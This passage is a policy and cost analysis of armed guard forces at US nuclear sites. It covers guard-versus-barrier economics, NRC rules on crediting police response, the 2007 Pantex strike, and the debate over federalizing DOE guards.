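| Nevada Test Site | 234 | 50 | 17 | 1,350 |
| Idaho National Laboratory | 223 | 50 | 9 | 890 |

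Another 376 supervisors worked outside the union agreements. If each of the 2,339 officers spent 1,700 hours a year on post, the six forces together could keep about 450 posts filled around the clock. Only 110 officers held unarmed security jobs. There were 802 who mainly defended fixed posts, 906 whose main duty was mobile combat to keep attackers from their target, and 74 who held other jobs, such as trainer or alarm operator.

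A site's total area is a poor guide to the size of its guard force. The Nevada Test Site is more than a thousand times as large as Y-12 but had fewer than half as many officers. The size of the protected area is a better guide. The two sites with the largest protected areas had the most officers, and the site with the smallest had the fewest. Savannah River is an exception, with 490 officers for a 16-acre protected area. According to GAO, the differences that may determine how many officers a site needs include mission, terrain and size. The plans that would explain each site's number are classified.

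## Spending on guards or on barriers

An operator pays for guards every year the site needs them, including their training, weapons and vehicles as well as their wages. A wall or a vault door is mostly a one-time cost, with smaller sums for upkeep. Guards and barriers can partly substitute for each other, because a larger force is more likely to win a fight, and barriers that delay attackers longer make it more likely that the guards will arrive in time.

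### Comparing the costs

In the worked case, adding guards raised the chance of winning from 0.8 to 0.95 and effectiveness from 0.56 to 0.67. If the site instead built a barrier that held the attackers for another 180 seconds after the alarm, they would need 540 seconds on average rather than 360, with a standard deviation of 162, while the guards would still need 240 to respond. The probability of interruption would rise from 0.70 to 0.82 and effectiveness to 0.65, almost as high as with the extra guards.

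Suppose also that the extra guards fill four round-the-clock posts. At 5.15 officers a post and $150,000 a year for each officer, they cost about $3.1 million a year. The operator can invest money until a payment is due, so at a 5 percent annual return, a dollar due in ten years costs 61 cents today. Discounted at that rate, 20 years of guard payments have a present value of about $38.5 million. A barrier with the same effect is the better buy if it costs less than that, also in present value, to build and maintain for 20 years.

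The cost of an officer is the least certain number in this calculation. *Security by Design Economics Analysis for Advanced Reactors and Small Modular Reactors* (Middleton, Reyes and colleagues, 2021), a study by three US national laboratories, assumes $90,000 a year, including overhead. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* requests $689.1 million for protective forces at NNSA sites, which employ more than 2,200 officers. That is about $313,000 per officer, but the request also covers shooting ranges, ammunition and vehicles, and some of those costs would remain if a site employed a few fewer officers.

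Now suppose a builder offers the barrier for $30 million and it needs almost no upkeep. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Assumption | Present value of the four posts | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| $150,000 an officer, 5 percent discount rate, 20 years | $38.5 million | Barrier |
| $90,000 an officer | $23.1 million | Guards |
| $313,000 an officer | $80.4 million | Barrier |
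| Pay rises 2 percent a year | $45.3 million | Barrier |
| 3 percent discount rate | $46.0 million | Barrier |
| 10 percent discount rate | $26.3 million | Guards |
| Site closes after 10 years | $23.9 million | Guards |

A high discount rate favors guards because most of their cost lies in the future. A company that has to earn 10 percent on its money may therefore sensibly hire guards where a government that borrows at 3 percent would build barriers.

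Maintenance can also make equipment more expensive than guards. Middleton and colleagues assume that electronic security equipment costs 10 percent of its purchase price to maintain each year. At that rate, a $30 million system would cost about $67 million over 20 years, far more than the guards. The most heavily equipped reactor in their study had $27.5 million of vibration cables, alarms and lights. Maintaining its electronics cost $2.8 million a year, slightly more than the cost of six round-the-clock guard posts. Concrete and steel need much less maintenance than sensors, so barriers and technology belong under separate headings in a budget.

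Extra delay also stops being useful sooner than extra guards do. A second barrier that added another 180 seconds would raise effectiveness only from 0.65 to 0.67, because the guards would already be arriving in time after nearly every alarm. Adding the four posts instead would raise it to 0.78. At the base prices, this site should build the first barrier and then hire the guards if it has money left.

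### What guard forces cost

The NNSA requested $1.31 billion for security in fiscal year 2027, with 53 percent going to protective forces. Another $251.4 million is for physical security systems, which include sensors, barriers, access control, counter-drone equipment and explosive-detecting dogs. The guard budget was $544.7 million in 2025, and the Energy Department expects it to reach $770.1 million in 2031, 12 percent more than in 2027. It expects spending on physical systems to grow by only 3 percent from 2027 to 2031. The department attributes the 2027 increase partly to higher labor rates and partly to new work, such as making plutonium weapon cores at Los Alamos and Savannah River.

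At US commercial nuclear plants, too, labor makes up more than 60 percent of physical security costs, and its share has grown rapidly since 2008, according to Middleton and colleagues. Idaho National Laboratory puts physical security at about 10 percent of a plant's operating and maintenance costs, so security labor takes up roughly 6 percent. *Proposed Rulemaking for Physical Security for Advanced Reactors* (2018), a note by the law firm Morgan Lewis, cites an estimate of more than $5 million a year for the armed guard force at one site. Meeting the legal minimum of ten armed responders takes about 52 people, who would cost about the same, $4.7 million a year at $90,000 each.

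### Guarding fewer places

DOE also expected to free guards by gathering its nuclear material into fewer places. In 2005 GAO described a plan to move the weapons-grade material at Savannah River from three widely separated areas into one. This would free more than 100 officers and could save over $100 million of the expected cost of defending against the threat DOE defined in 2004. The site planned to use many of those officers to better protect the remaining area.

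GAO also reported the cost of leaving material where it was. Hanford, a cleanup site in Washington State, had planned to ship most of its material to Savannah River. Limits on transport and storage stalled the move, and Hanford faced about $85 million a year in extra protection costs. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee planned to dilute its material into a form less useful to a thief, and faced extra security costs approaching $43 million a year if it didn't.

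These forecasts assumed the 2004 threat, which DOE replaced the following year, so the real savings may have been smaller. The savings were also hard to achieve because two DOE offices had not agreed which of them would pay most of Oak Ridge's security bill while the material stayed, and DOE had no department-wide plan for moving material between sites. One office may have to pay for a shipment or a new vault while another saves on guards.

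A site can also shrink the area it guards without sending anything away. Congress provided $54 million in fiscal year 2025 for a project to reduce the protected area at Y-12.

### Buildings that need fewer guards

Designers can plan a new building to need fewer guards. Middleton and colleagues tested this on a hypothetical small reactor, comparing 70 combinations of five equipment levels and 14 guarding levels. The cheapest option with at least a 90 percent chance of interrupting an attack had two guards on duty at all times and about $1.6 million of basic equipment, mainly a fence. Raising the number on duty from two to six cost $24 million in present value, and the chance of interruption did not improve until the sixth guard. Because the study measured only the chance of interruption, it is better evidence of how many guards a site needs to arrive in time than of how many it needs in all.

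*Security-by-Design* (Evans and McCullough, 2025), a Sandia report, compares two ways to protect another hypothetical small reactor. One relied on barriers strong enough to delay attackers until responders arrived from outside the site. The other kept responders on site and redesigned the building around them.

| | Off-site responders, heavy barriers | On-site responders, redesigned building |
|---|---|---|
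| Armed responders | 10 | 4 |
| All security posts | 19 | 12 |
| Security staff | 76 | 48 |
| Security technology | $5.98 million, excluding concrete barriers | $6.66 million |

The design with more delay needed more people, because responders who arrive late may face attackers who already hold good positions inside. Barriers that delay attackers therefore help only if the guards can still defeat them. The 28 extra people would cost $4.2 million a year at $150,000 each, or about $52 million over 20 years discounted at 5 percent, while the technology costs differed by less than $1 million. The result comes from a two-day tabletop exercise with an invented reactor and invented attackers, so the exact headcounts deserve less weight than the reason for the gap.

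Some of the saving came from ordinary layout decisions. Evans and McCullough moved the office buildings out of the protected area, which gave responders a clearer view and meant fewer employees needed the most demanding vetting. They also replaced large armored guard positions with smaller ones built into the walls, which saved more than $8 million and worked better in the exercise.

Sandia's researchers don't fully agree about building underground. Sandia National Laboratories (2026) recommends it for very small reactors because it can shrink the vehicle barrier and leave more room to delay attackers, which may reduce the number of responders needed. Evans and McCullough, writing about different reactors, advise keeping the underground part small, since a design above ground can be about as secure for less money. The choice may depend on the cost of digging.

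A reactor design that needs only four armed responders saves little if the law requires ten. The NRC's *Draft Regulatory Analysis for the Proposed Rule* (2024), written for an earlier proposal on advanced reactors, estimated that having fewer armed responders and moving the second alarm station off site could save owners more than $200 million at a 7 percent discount rate, or about $400 million at 3 percent. The NRC didn't credit these savings to the rule, because owners could get the same relief by applying for exemptions.

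Security savings alone rarely justify a new building. Y-12's Uranium Processing Facility will take over work now done in a building that does not meet modern security standards, and the Department of Energy puts the new facility's cost at $10.35 billion. Dismissing all 509 unionized officers Y-12 had in 2008, at $313,000 a year each, would save about $160 million a year, so recovering the cost would take 65 years even without discounting. The plant needs the building to process uranium safely, so the savings on guards should be compared only with the extra cost of its security features.

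### Remotely operated weapons

A remotely operated weapon is a gun on a fixed mount that a guard aims and fires from a protected room. DOE expected such technology to reduce the danger to officers and offset the cost of hiring more of them. GAO found at least two energy research and cleanup sites considering it in 2005. American City & County's *Remote Weapons System Deployed At Oak Ridge Nuclear Plant* describes a system Sandia developed for Y-12 that lets officers control machine guns with a joystick from up to a mile away.

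Commercial plants have moved more slowly. Idaho National Laboratory (2024) reported computer modeling of these weapons for two plants, River Bend in Louisiana and Monticello in Minnesota. The laboratory's *Advanced Security Technologies* sets a goal of helping at least one plant install them.

The saving depends on how many posts one operator can replace. In the invented case, one round-the-clock post costs about $9.6 million over 20 years. If an operator at a console does the work of three guards at fixed posts, the site saves two posts and could spend up to $19 million on the weapons and their upkeep. If every weapon needs its own operator, the site saves no salaries, but its officers are safer. Several weapons may also share one control room or network, and its failure would disable them all.

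GAO found reason for caution about technology in general, because DOE's program for developing security equipment had produced little that sites could use. The department requested only $14.5 million for the program in fiscal year 2006, about 1 percent of its security budget.

### The case for keeping people

Barriers age, so an operator comparing them with guards can include the cost of replacement. The 2027 request includes money to replace NNSA security equipment that is well past its designed lifespan and needs more maintenance and testing. If the $30 million barrier had to be rebuilt after ten years, the present value of its cost would rise to about $48 million, and the guards would be cheaper. The barrier would still be cheaper if it and its replacement each cost less than about $24 million.

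A wall also can't tell a lost contractor from an attacker, question a visitor, notice that a colleague is behaving oddly or decide that an alarm is false. This is a strong reason to keep the people who do those jobs, but a weaker reason to keep as many guards waiting for an attack. In the cheaper design by Evans and McCullough, eight of the 12 posts belonged to supervisors, alarm operators and officers who search and escort people. The savings came almost entirely from having fewer armed responders.

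Guards are easier to relocate than barriers. When weapons-grade material was removed from a storage building in Idaho in 2005, many of the building's officers could transfer to a neighboring site that needed them to meet DOE's new threat policy. DOE changed that policy four times between 2003 and 2008, and a barrier designed for one version may be too weak or needlessly expensive under the next. An operator that expects its threat or mission to change soon has good reason to spend more on guards, as does one whose site is about to close.

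Barriers can also interfere with safety and daily work. A door that holds attackers for ten minutes may also hold up firefighters or a technician who has to reach a failing pump, and every delivery has to pass the same gates. Guards can open a route in an emergency, but they can also misjudge whom to let through. The main remedy is to plan for security before construction, when designers can still separate daily traffic from the most sensitive rooms and include exits that open freely from the inside. Evans, Stromberg and colleagues (2023), in *U.S. Domestic Molten Salt Reactor*, argue that this costs much less over a plant's lifetime than adding security afterwards. An existing site has fewer choices, and hiring guards may be the only improvement it can make without disrupting its work.

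## Counting on police or soldiers from outside the site

Police officers cost a site's owner little, because taxpayers already pay their salaries. Most guarded sites expect police to come in an emergency, but an owner who counts them toward the defense also hires fewer guards, or builds fewer barriers, than the site would need if no police came. The owner can justify that only if enough officers can reach the attackers before they finish, at any hour of any day.

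### What a 15-minute response is worth

In the worked case, the attackers still needed 360 seconds when the alarm sounded, and the site's guards needed 240 seconds to arrive. Suppose police replace those guards and need 900 seconds on average. If the standard deviation of each time is still 30 percent of its average, the combined standard deviation is √(108² + 270²), or 291 seconds. The average margin is (360 − 900) / 291, or −1.86 standard deviations, so the police arrive in time after only about 3 percent of the alarms they receive. The probability that the alarm sounds and the message reaches them is 0.855, so the probability of interruption is 0.855 × 0.032, or about 0.03.

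| Average police response | Interruption if attackers need 6 more minutes | Time attackers must still need for an interruption of 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.57 | 7.5 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 0.11 | 15 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 0.03 | 22.5 minutes |
| 30 minutes | Below 0.01 | 45 minutes |

With its own guards, the site had a 0.70 probability of interrupting an attack. To match that with a 15-minute police response, the owner would have to add 16.5 minutes of delay to the existing six, all of it after the first alarm. Further delay would help less, with a total of 30 minutes raising the probability to 0.80 and 45 minutes raising it to 0.84. It can't exceed 0.855, because in the remaining cases the police never get the call.

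Barriers that delay attackers for 16.5 minutes may cost more than the guards they replace. The hypothetical barrier in the cost comparison held attackers for 180 seconds and cost $30 million. At that rate, 16.5 minutes of delay would cost $165 million, while ten round-the-clock guard posts would cost about $96 million over 20 years. Delay may be much cheaper in a new building, or where the asset is small enough to fit in one very strong vault.

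The response time used in the calculation should be the time until enough officers with suitable weapons are in position. The time a department takes to get its first patrol car to an ordinary emergency call is too short, because one or two patrol officers are unlikely to defeat a trained, armed group. If the first car takes 15 minutes but a tactical team from the next county takes an hour, the plan scores 0.70 only if the attackers still need 90 minutes. If other work keeps police from coming one time in ten, that score falls to 0.63.

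### How the NRC has treated local police

For decades, the NRC interpreted its rules to mean that reactor owners had to defeat the design basis threat without help from local, state or federal officers, according to its *Law Enforcement Response in Power Reactor Physical Protection Programs* (2025). Owners still had to keep agreements with police where practicable, and the Congressional Research Service (2008) noted that local officers were supposed to help plant guards in an attack. The orders that the NRC issued after the 2001 attacks also led to closer coordination with police, according to the Federal Register's *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2009).

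The old policy had a practical advantage, because the NRC can inspect a license holder and order it to fix a weak defense but has no authority over a sheriff. Its drawback was that it treated a plant's guards as if they would fight alone for as long as an attack lasted.

The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, asked for permission to count a police tactical team that helps plant operators prevent or limit a release, according to a presentation published by the IAEA. The presentation lists what would make this credible, including procedures, equipment, training and drills for the police team.

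In October 2018, the NRC's commissioners asked their staff for ways to credit plant owners for police response. The staff's reply, *Crediting Options for Operator Actions and Law Enforcement Response*, also covered emergency work by plant operators and portable backup equipment. In July 2020, the staff proposed a method called security bounding time.

### Security bounding time

A plant's security bounding time runs from the start of an attack until the police have carried out an agreed plan, the attackers can no longer interfere, and operators have finished the work that prevents damage to the reactor core or spent fuel. An invented example shows how an owner might use it:

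Minute 0, attack begins → minute 60, police have cleared the area → minute 90, operators have connected a spare pump → minute 150, fuel damage would begin

The security bounding time is 90 minutes. If attackers wrecked a pump whose loss would damage the fuel after 150 minutes, operators would have an hour left when the bounding time ended, so the owner could argue that guards need not stop every attempt to reach that pump. But the guards would still have to protect, without police help, any equipment whose loss would damage the fuel after 40 minutes.

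Police who arrive after 15 minutes would almost always be too late to stop an attack that takes six minutes, but they may well help stop one that takes two and a half hours. Even with a one-hour margin, operators would finish too late in about 13 percent of attacks if both times in the example had a standard deviation of 30 percent.

The commissioners took almost four years to decide. Hanson (2020), in *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-20-0070*, approved part of the staff's proposal and disapproved another part. Wright (2021), in *Commissioner Wright's Comments on SECY-20-0070*, supported the staff and praised an approach that "accepts well-managed risks". In June 2024 the Commission approved a new reading of the existing rules, and in January 2025 the NRC published it for comment.

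The 2025 text would let the owner of an operating reactor include police in its protection program if the owner could justify its own security bounding time. Police officers would not have to meet the training rules for plant guards. The NRC acknowledged that owners can't compel police to maintain the capabilities they promise, but it was confident that police would honor their commitments. It borrowed this reasoning from its emergency planning rules, which assume that officials will do their best in a real emergency. That assumption is fair, but officers handling a highway accident 30 miles away could do their best and still arrive too late.

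### What changed in 2026

The June 2026 proposal goes further than the new reading. It would remove the minimum of ten armed responders and let owners rely on police or other off-site responders for part of the armed response. An owner could rely on them for all of it with the Commission's prior approval. The NRC attached several conditions:

- The owner must provide enough delay for the outside responders to arrive, stop the attackers and defeat them.
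- The response must have layers, so that no single failure leaves the plant unable to defeat the design basis threat.
- The owner must have a substitute ready for times when the police are absent or below strength.
- The owner must give police the information they need about the site and offer them periodic training.
- Police would remain exempt from the guards' training rules, but the owner's program for testing its armed response would have to include them.

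The third condition may be the hardest to meet, because the same proposal requires any substitute to protect the plant as well as the missing measure did. An owner that relied entirely on a sheriff's department would need other armed responders whenever a storm or a large fire kept the deputies away. If the owner kept spare guards for such days, it would lose much of the saving.

UCS opposes the change. Its nuclear safety expert, Edwin Lyman, argues that competing duties could delay local officers, and that they lack the training and resources to defeat modern terrorists. The conditions on delay and substitutes partly address the risk of delay. They do less about training and resources, because the owner must offer training but police need not accept it. How well the proposal works will depend on whether the NRC, when approving plans, requires officers to show in exercises that they can do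 the job or accepts signed agreements as sufficient.

Designers of new reactors already have more choice over security. The NRC's *Alternative Physical Security Requirements for Advanced Reactors*, proposed in August 2024, aimed to reduce the need for case-by-case exemptions for small modular reactors and reactors that don't use ordinary water as a coolant. In March 2026, the agency completed Part 53, a separate licensing system for advanced reactors, more than a year before its legal deadline (*NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*, Nuclear News, 2026). Applicants under Part 53 can choose between the traditional security rule and a more flexible one, section 73.100. The June proposal would extend that choice to new applicants under the older licensing systems.

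If these designs release radioactive material slowly, or if designers can surround the important equipment with barriers from the start, they suit off-site responders better than existing plants do. In Evans and McCullough's exercise, however, the design that relied on off-site responders needed more security staff.

The June proposal also covers theft of Category II material, one step below Category I. Owners would have to notify local police and delay thieves long enough for responders to hinder them and help recover the material. Police are a more realistic part of this plan because it does not depend on denial.

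The ten-responder minimum remains until the NRC finishes the rule. The agency estimates that the whole package, which also covers drug testing, fatigue and other subjects, would save about $560 million over 30 years at a 7 percent discount rate.

### Agreements, drills and command

The June proposal would require owners, as far as practicable, to keep up-to-date agreements with police that include estimated response times and capabilities. A timed drill deserves more trust than an estimate written by people who want the plan to work. The most useful drills would include nights and weekends, when fewer officers are on duty, and run until the whole team is in position.

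Officers who rarely enter a site also need to learn the building and its hazards, including radioactive areas at a reactor, or high-voltage equipment, battery rooms and fire-suppression gas at a data center. Joint drills also teach police and guards to recognize each other, which matters when both groups carry rifles and arrive from different directions.

Even a good agreement with outside responders can fail if they can't reach the guards by radio. The proposal would require continuous communication with off-site responders and at least one alarm station that can still summon help after any single act of sabotage. A telephone line to the police dispatcher would bring officers to the gate, but they would then need to talk to the guards inside. If the two groups use different frequencies or encryption, the site can lend officers its own radios, set up a shared channel, or place a police liaison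 beside the guards' commander. Each solution needs testing inside the buildings, where thick walls may block the signal.

The agreement should also settle who gives orders. The guards' commander knows the site and where every responder is, while the police commander has wider legal powers and controls the reinforcements. Under the common system that American emergency services normally use, an arriving commander takes over only after a briefing, or several agencies command jointly. Guards and police should practice this together, because the handover may come when the guards are busiest.

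Command may change again when the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) arrives. The Atomic Energy Act makes the FBI responsible for investigating crimes under the act, and the bureau also leads federal terrorism investigations. Its tactical teams are much better prepared for an armed standoff than a small police department. But a team flying in would probably need hours, so a site can plan on it for recapture or a long siege, but not for the first minutes of an attack.

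### Soldiers

After the attacks of September 2001, several governors, including those of New York, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, sent National Guard troops, part-time soldiers whom a governor can call up, to nuclear plants. Troops posted at the gate can respond about as fast as the site's guards, so they can add to the force that fights first. An attack that lasts minutes would be over before troops at home could get orders, weapons and transport.

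The National Guard is therefore most useful when a government has warning of a threat or expects a dangerous period. An owner can't count on it permanently, because the governor decides when troops come and leave and may need them elsewhere, such as for a flood. Federal law, with some exceptions, bars the regular Army from civilian police work, but not Guard troops under a governor's command.

Outside forces have a larger role when attackers exceed the design basis threat. The NRC says plant owners, the military, homeland security agencies and police share responsibility for defending the country's critical infrastructure. In such an attack, it expects all of them to use whatever resources they need, and it expects the plant's guards to fight even when they are outmatched.

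### The burden on small departments

Commercial data centers generally have no armed guards, so police are usually their entire armed response. Goldenberg (2026) argued in *Protecting America's data centers is becoming a local policing challenge*, published in October on the police news site Police1, that growing threats to these buildings put new demands on local departments. He wants chiefs and sheriffs to have a say in planning, and industry to help them plan, train and prepare for emergencies.

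A staffing calculation supports his concern. A department needs about 52 officers to keep ten available at all hours, by the same arithmetic that applies to guard posts. A rural department with 15 patrol officers can keep about three on duty. Sending all three to the data center would leave the rest of the county uncovered, and three officers would still be too few against a serious attack.

Training would be much cheaper than extra officers. If a company paid all 15 officers $75 an hour in overtime for two eight-hour training days a year, it would spend $18,000, about 2 percent of the cost of one round-the-clock guard post at $150,000 an officer. It seems reasonable to ask a company that relies on these officers to pay for that and for compatible radios. But training would not put a fourth officer on the road at night, so the company would still need its own guards, more barriers to slow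 intruders, or an agreement with a larger force.

Some towns may gain more from growth than they lose. In the Times Republican's *How can a data center help a police department?* (2026), the police chief of Altoona, Iowa, home to a large Meta data center, describes an expanding department and a new public safety building since 2017. A growing town can afford more officers, but a site's owner still has to find out how many would come at three in the morning and how long they would take.

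## Who employs the guards: contractors, the federal government or a dedicated police force

An owner that can't count on police to arrive in time needs armed guards on the site. Contractors employ the guards at DOE's weapons sites, while a dedicated police force, the Civil Nuclear Constabulary, protects Britain's civil nuclear sites. In the United States, federal agents employed directly by the NNSA guard the convoys that carry weapons and weapons-grade material between DOE's sites. An owner can hire a guard company on its own authority, but only a government can create a police force or a force of federal agents.

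The American columns below describe 2008, the year for which GAO collected its data.

| | Contractor guards at DOE sites | Federal convoy agents | Civil Nuclear Constabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who commands them | A private company | NNSA managers | A chief constable |
| Who pays | DOE, through the contract | DOE directly | Mainly the site operators |
| Can they strike? | Yes, once their union agreement expires | No | No |
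| Retirement | Varies by site | From age 50 after 20 years | Later than other police officers |
| Who answers for failures | The company, then DOE | The NNSA | The chief constable and a police authority |
| Legal powers | Limited powers of arrest | Limited powers of arrest | Police powers at and near the sites |

### Separate contracts at six sites

DOE's 2,339 unionized guards worked under three kinds of contract, which determined how directly the government could instruct them. At Y-12, Savannah River and the Nevada Test Site, the government itself hired the guard company, and the guards' managers reported to federal officials. At Pantex and Idaho, the company that ran the site also employed the guards. At Los Alamos, the laboratory's operator hired a guard company as a subcontractor. The NNSA had no contract with that company, so its officials had to send instructions through the operator.

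Each site also had its own union agreement. The top hourly rate for officers trained in mobile combat ranged from $22.64 in Idaho to $25.14 at Los Alamos. Basic training lasted nine to 16 weeks, depending on the site. Most sites used the same rifle, but the six sites used three models of handgun and four types of grenade launcher.

DOE tells its contractors what result it wants and largely leaves the method to them, which GAO said may let each site fit its security to its own mission and needs. The resulting differences between sites become a problem when one site has to borrow officers from another, as it does in a strike.

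### What happened when guards went on strike

Contractor guards can legally strike when their union agreement expires. In March 1989, the guards at Los Alamos walked out in a dispute with their employer, Mason & Hanger, and supervisors and non-union workers replaced them. A laboratory spokesman said security was "not in any jeopardy" (Associated Press, *Guards Go on Strike at Los Alamos Lab*).

GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (1990) gives reasons to doubt him. DOE did not check whether the replacement force at Los Alamos was adequate until six weeks into the strike. It waived medical and fitness requirements for the replacements, many of whom failed at least one of 12 minimum skills. DOE had also failed to notice or correct weaknesses among the regular guards, 75 percent of whom lacked at least one of nine skills needed for a minimum level of protection.

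The 2007 guard strike at Pantex lasted 44 days. According to a letter that POGO (2007) sent to the Secretary of Energy during the strike, about 200 replacements filled in for 537 officers. Some replacements were supervisors from other weapons sites and others were federal convoy agents. They received one week of training on Pantex's weapons and tactics, although some used different weapons in their regular jobs.

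The replacements worked 72 hours a week, so 200 of them could fill about 86 round-the-clock posts. The 537 regular officers, at 1,700 hours a year each, could fill about 104. The gap in posts was much smaller than the gap in headcount only because the replacements worked such long hours. On a 40-hour week, they could have filled about 48.

Replacement guards can't work long hours indefinitely. DOE's security chief, Glenn Podonsky, told senators that his inspectors had visited 10 to 12 days into the strike and were confident that the material was protected, "but beyond that, we become very concerned." The strike went on for another month. The inspectors couldn't test the replacements with a mock attack because there weren't enough spare guards to protect the plant during the test.

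The strike also strained other sites. POGO reported that Y-12 sent 15 to 20 supervisors to Pantex, and that those who stayed behind were working more than 80 hours a week. Mixing contractor and federal employees made supervision difficult too. The contractor at Pantex had no authority over the federal agents, so unarmed federal office staff with no training for the job had to supervise them.

A complaint also alleged that officials had failed to provide properly trained replacements. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Investigation Memorandum* (2007) describes it as an allegation of false certifications about the replacements' testing.

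The NNSA's administrator nevertheless wrote in 2009 that the agency had shown it could manage strikes effectively with replacement guards. During the 44-day strike at Pantex, it had shown only that it could keep posts filled. Nobody attacked the plant then, and nobody had tested whether the replacements could have stopped an attack.

### Why the guards wanted to become federal employees

The Pantex dispute began over guards' careers. DOE's Tactical Response Force plan required many guards to meet tougher fitness and weapons standards. Pantex's contractor at first applied the tougher combat standard to every post, which could have disqualified many older officers. DOE had also issued a policy in 2006 to limit what it would owe for its contractors' pensions, so the guards faced both shorter careers and smaller pensions. The agreement that ended the strike let some officers meet an easier standard,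 and DOE withdrew the pension policy.

An officer who could no longer meet a standard could apply for a less demanding job, usually at lower pay. At Savannah River, moving from mobile combat to an unarmed post would have cut an officer's top rate from $24.84 an hour to $18.81, or about $12,500 a year on a 40-hour week. Such jobs were also scarce, partly because budget cuts had eliminated some.

The National Council of Security Police, a coalition of guard unions, concluded that its members should become federal employees. Its president, Mike Stumbo, made the case in March 2010 at a hearing recorded in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *The Protective Forces at the Department of Energy* (2011). He argued that guarding nuclear weapons is a government function and that a company's interest in profit conflicts with its duty to perform well. He estimated that an officer has about 20 prime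 years and said that many trained officers were leaving for local police departments. He also pointed out that the military and the convoy agents who guard nuclear weapons already worked for the government.

POGO made a similar argument in a November 2007 letter to the NNSA, and objected that a foreign corporation owned one of the guard companies. It quoted a 2004 memorandum by Podonsky and Linton Brooks, then the NNSA's administrator, who argued that people asked to kill or die for their country should have the government's full support. In its letter during the strike, POGO had also objected to the contractor's incentives. Pantex was still working to its full production schedule, and POGO thought this was probably because the operator's bonuses depended on it. The plant would have been easier to defend if it had locked its material in vaults during the strike.

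A government agency can be under the same pressure to deliver on time as a contractor, which weakens the argument about profit. The NNSA sets the production schedule at Pantex and writes the production bonus into the contract. It could pay for security performance instead, or order the plant to stop work during a strike. Even with federal guards, the plant's owner would still have wanted weapons delivered on time.

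### Why DOE said no

DOE considered federal guards several times, usually after a strike or the threat of one. A 1992 review found no clear evidence that they would save much money or improve security. A 1997 report raised concerns about an aging force and about replacing guards during a strike, but recommended remedies other than federalization. A 2004 DOE study favored a federal force "in principle", partly because it would make training and equipment more uniform. Two NNSA studies in 2008, after the Pantex strike, made no firm recommendation. One listed options ranging from federalizing some armed officers at some sites to putting all of them under a new agency.

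On January 13, 2009, DOE's leaders dropped the idea. They wrote that the change would be expensive and would improve security little, if at all. Podonsky later told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the department had decided largely for reasons other than cost. The department expected instability during a long changeover and thought it could get the main benefits by improving the contracts. It also doubted that a centrally run force would fit a department that lets each site manage itself. Stumbo believed the budget had been the overriding reason.

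In 1990, GAO estimated that federal guards would cost at least $15 million a year less in wages and benefits than contractors. By 2010 it could not produce a reliable comparison, because the cost of either kind of force would depend on features such as early pensions. Podonsky said that DOE also lacked hard data.

Overtime was one of the main uncertainties, as it made up as much as half of the pay for hours worked. Suppose the base wage is $24 an hour, so overtime costs $36. A new officer draws pay for 2,080 hours a year but spends about 1,700 on post, so each hour on post costs about $29 in wages. Hiring is cheaper than overtime only if the new officer's benefits, vetting, training and equipment cost less than about $11,300 a year. A generous early pension could easily use up that margin. In that case, the reform the unions wanted would have strengthened the financial case for relying on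 overtime, and long hours wear officers out.

The change could also have hurt the officers who asked for it. Under the law in 2010, the government would probably have classed them as ordinary federal security guards, who don't qualify for early retirement. Officials at the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal employment, told GAO that the officers would have to compete for their own jobs and that veterans would have priority. Most top pay rates would have fallen, and an officer might have needed up to 18 years to reach the top of a federal pay grade, compared with three years or less under most of the contractors' union agreements.

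Congress could have passed a law to provide early retirement, but it would have come too late for many officers. The personnel office strongly opposed counting years worked for a contractor, so a 45-year-old with 15 years at Pantex would have started again from zero and reached 20 years of federal service at 65. An officer of that age might not have been hired at all, because federal positions with early retirement often have a maximum entry age of 37.

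These are strong objections to converting an existing force, but they have little bearing on whether a federal force would be better once it existed. GAO found that neither model was clearly superior and that either could provide effective security if well managed. It also warned against comparing the best version of one with the worst of the other. Contractors can offer better pensions, for example, and a federal agency can let its site managers make daily decisions.

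### The convoy agents

The NNSA's Office of Secure Transportation, which runs the convoys, is the closest thing to a test of the federal model. In September 2008 it had 363 federal agents in three commands that reported to one headquarters in Albuquerque. All the agents were under the same pay system, which let managers raise pay faster for good performance, and they had no right to bargain collectively.

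Their basic training lasted 21 weeks, and they spent about a third of their working time in training, far more than most site guards do. This probably makes them better prepared, but it is expensive. If a site guard spent a third of 2,080 paid hours in training and another 240 on leave or sick, about 1,150 hours would be left for guard duty, and a round-the-clock post would need between seven and eight officers instead of about five.

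In 1998 Congress let the agents retire at 50 after 20 years of service, although the personnel office had ruled that they weren't law enforcement officers. They received credit for their earlier years because they were already federal employees, and DOE paid about $18 million over four years to cover that credit. The guards would have had no earlier federal service to count.

Guarding convoys also suits a federal force. Convoys cross many state, local and tribal police jurisdictions, and agents may travel for as many as 15 days a month. DOE requires the agents to keep attackers from touching any Category I material, even though they work in public places with no fence or vault to slow an attack. Site guards work behind elaborate defenses and have to coordinate every day with the company that runs the plant, so a force that succeeds at guarding convoys might not be the best one for a weapons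 plant.

Federal status doesn't end disputes over pay either. A 2004 DOE working group noted that even the federal convoy force had had difficult labor relations. In the early 1950s, some of the federal guards at Los Alamos appealed to the President and Congress when the government moved to lower their pay grade to match that of other federal guards. In 2010, contractor officers worried about the same comparison with ordinary federal guards.

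### What DOE did instead

DOE tried to fix the contractor system. The NNSA standardized uniforms, set up a common way to buy ammunition and predicted that joint purchasing would cut equipment costs by 20 percent by 2013. A study group of DOE officials and union leaders made 29 recommendations on careers and pensions. The recommendations included more jobs for officers who could no longer meet combat standards, temporary protection against pay cuts, and pensions that officers could take from one site to another.

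Stumbo told senators that carrying out all 29 recommendations would leave no significant problem unsolved. This suggests the unions cared more about the terms of the job than about who employed the guards. POGO was also willing to accept a single contract covering all the sites, with a pension like that of federal police, until the government could take over.

By March 2010, work had begun on about 17 of the 29 recommendations, while the other 12 concerned harder matters such as pensions and disability. The Department of Energy's *Implementation Plan for the 29 Recommendations* (2011) promised detailed studies of retirement options but committed no significant new money. It also promised a separate analysis of whether the government was relying too heavily on contractors for this kind of work, so DOE had not entirely settled the question two years after rejecting federalization.

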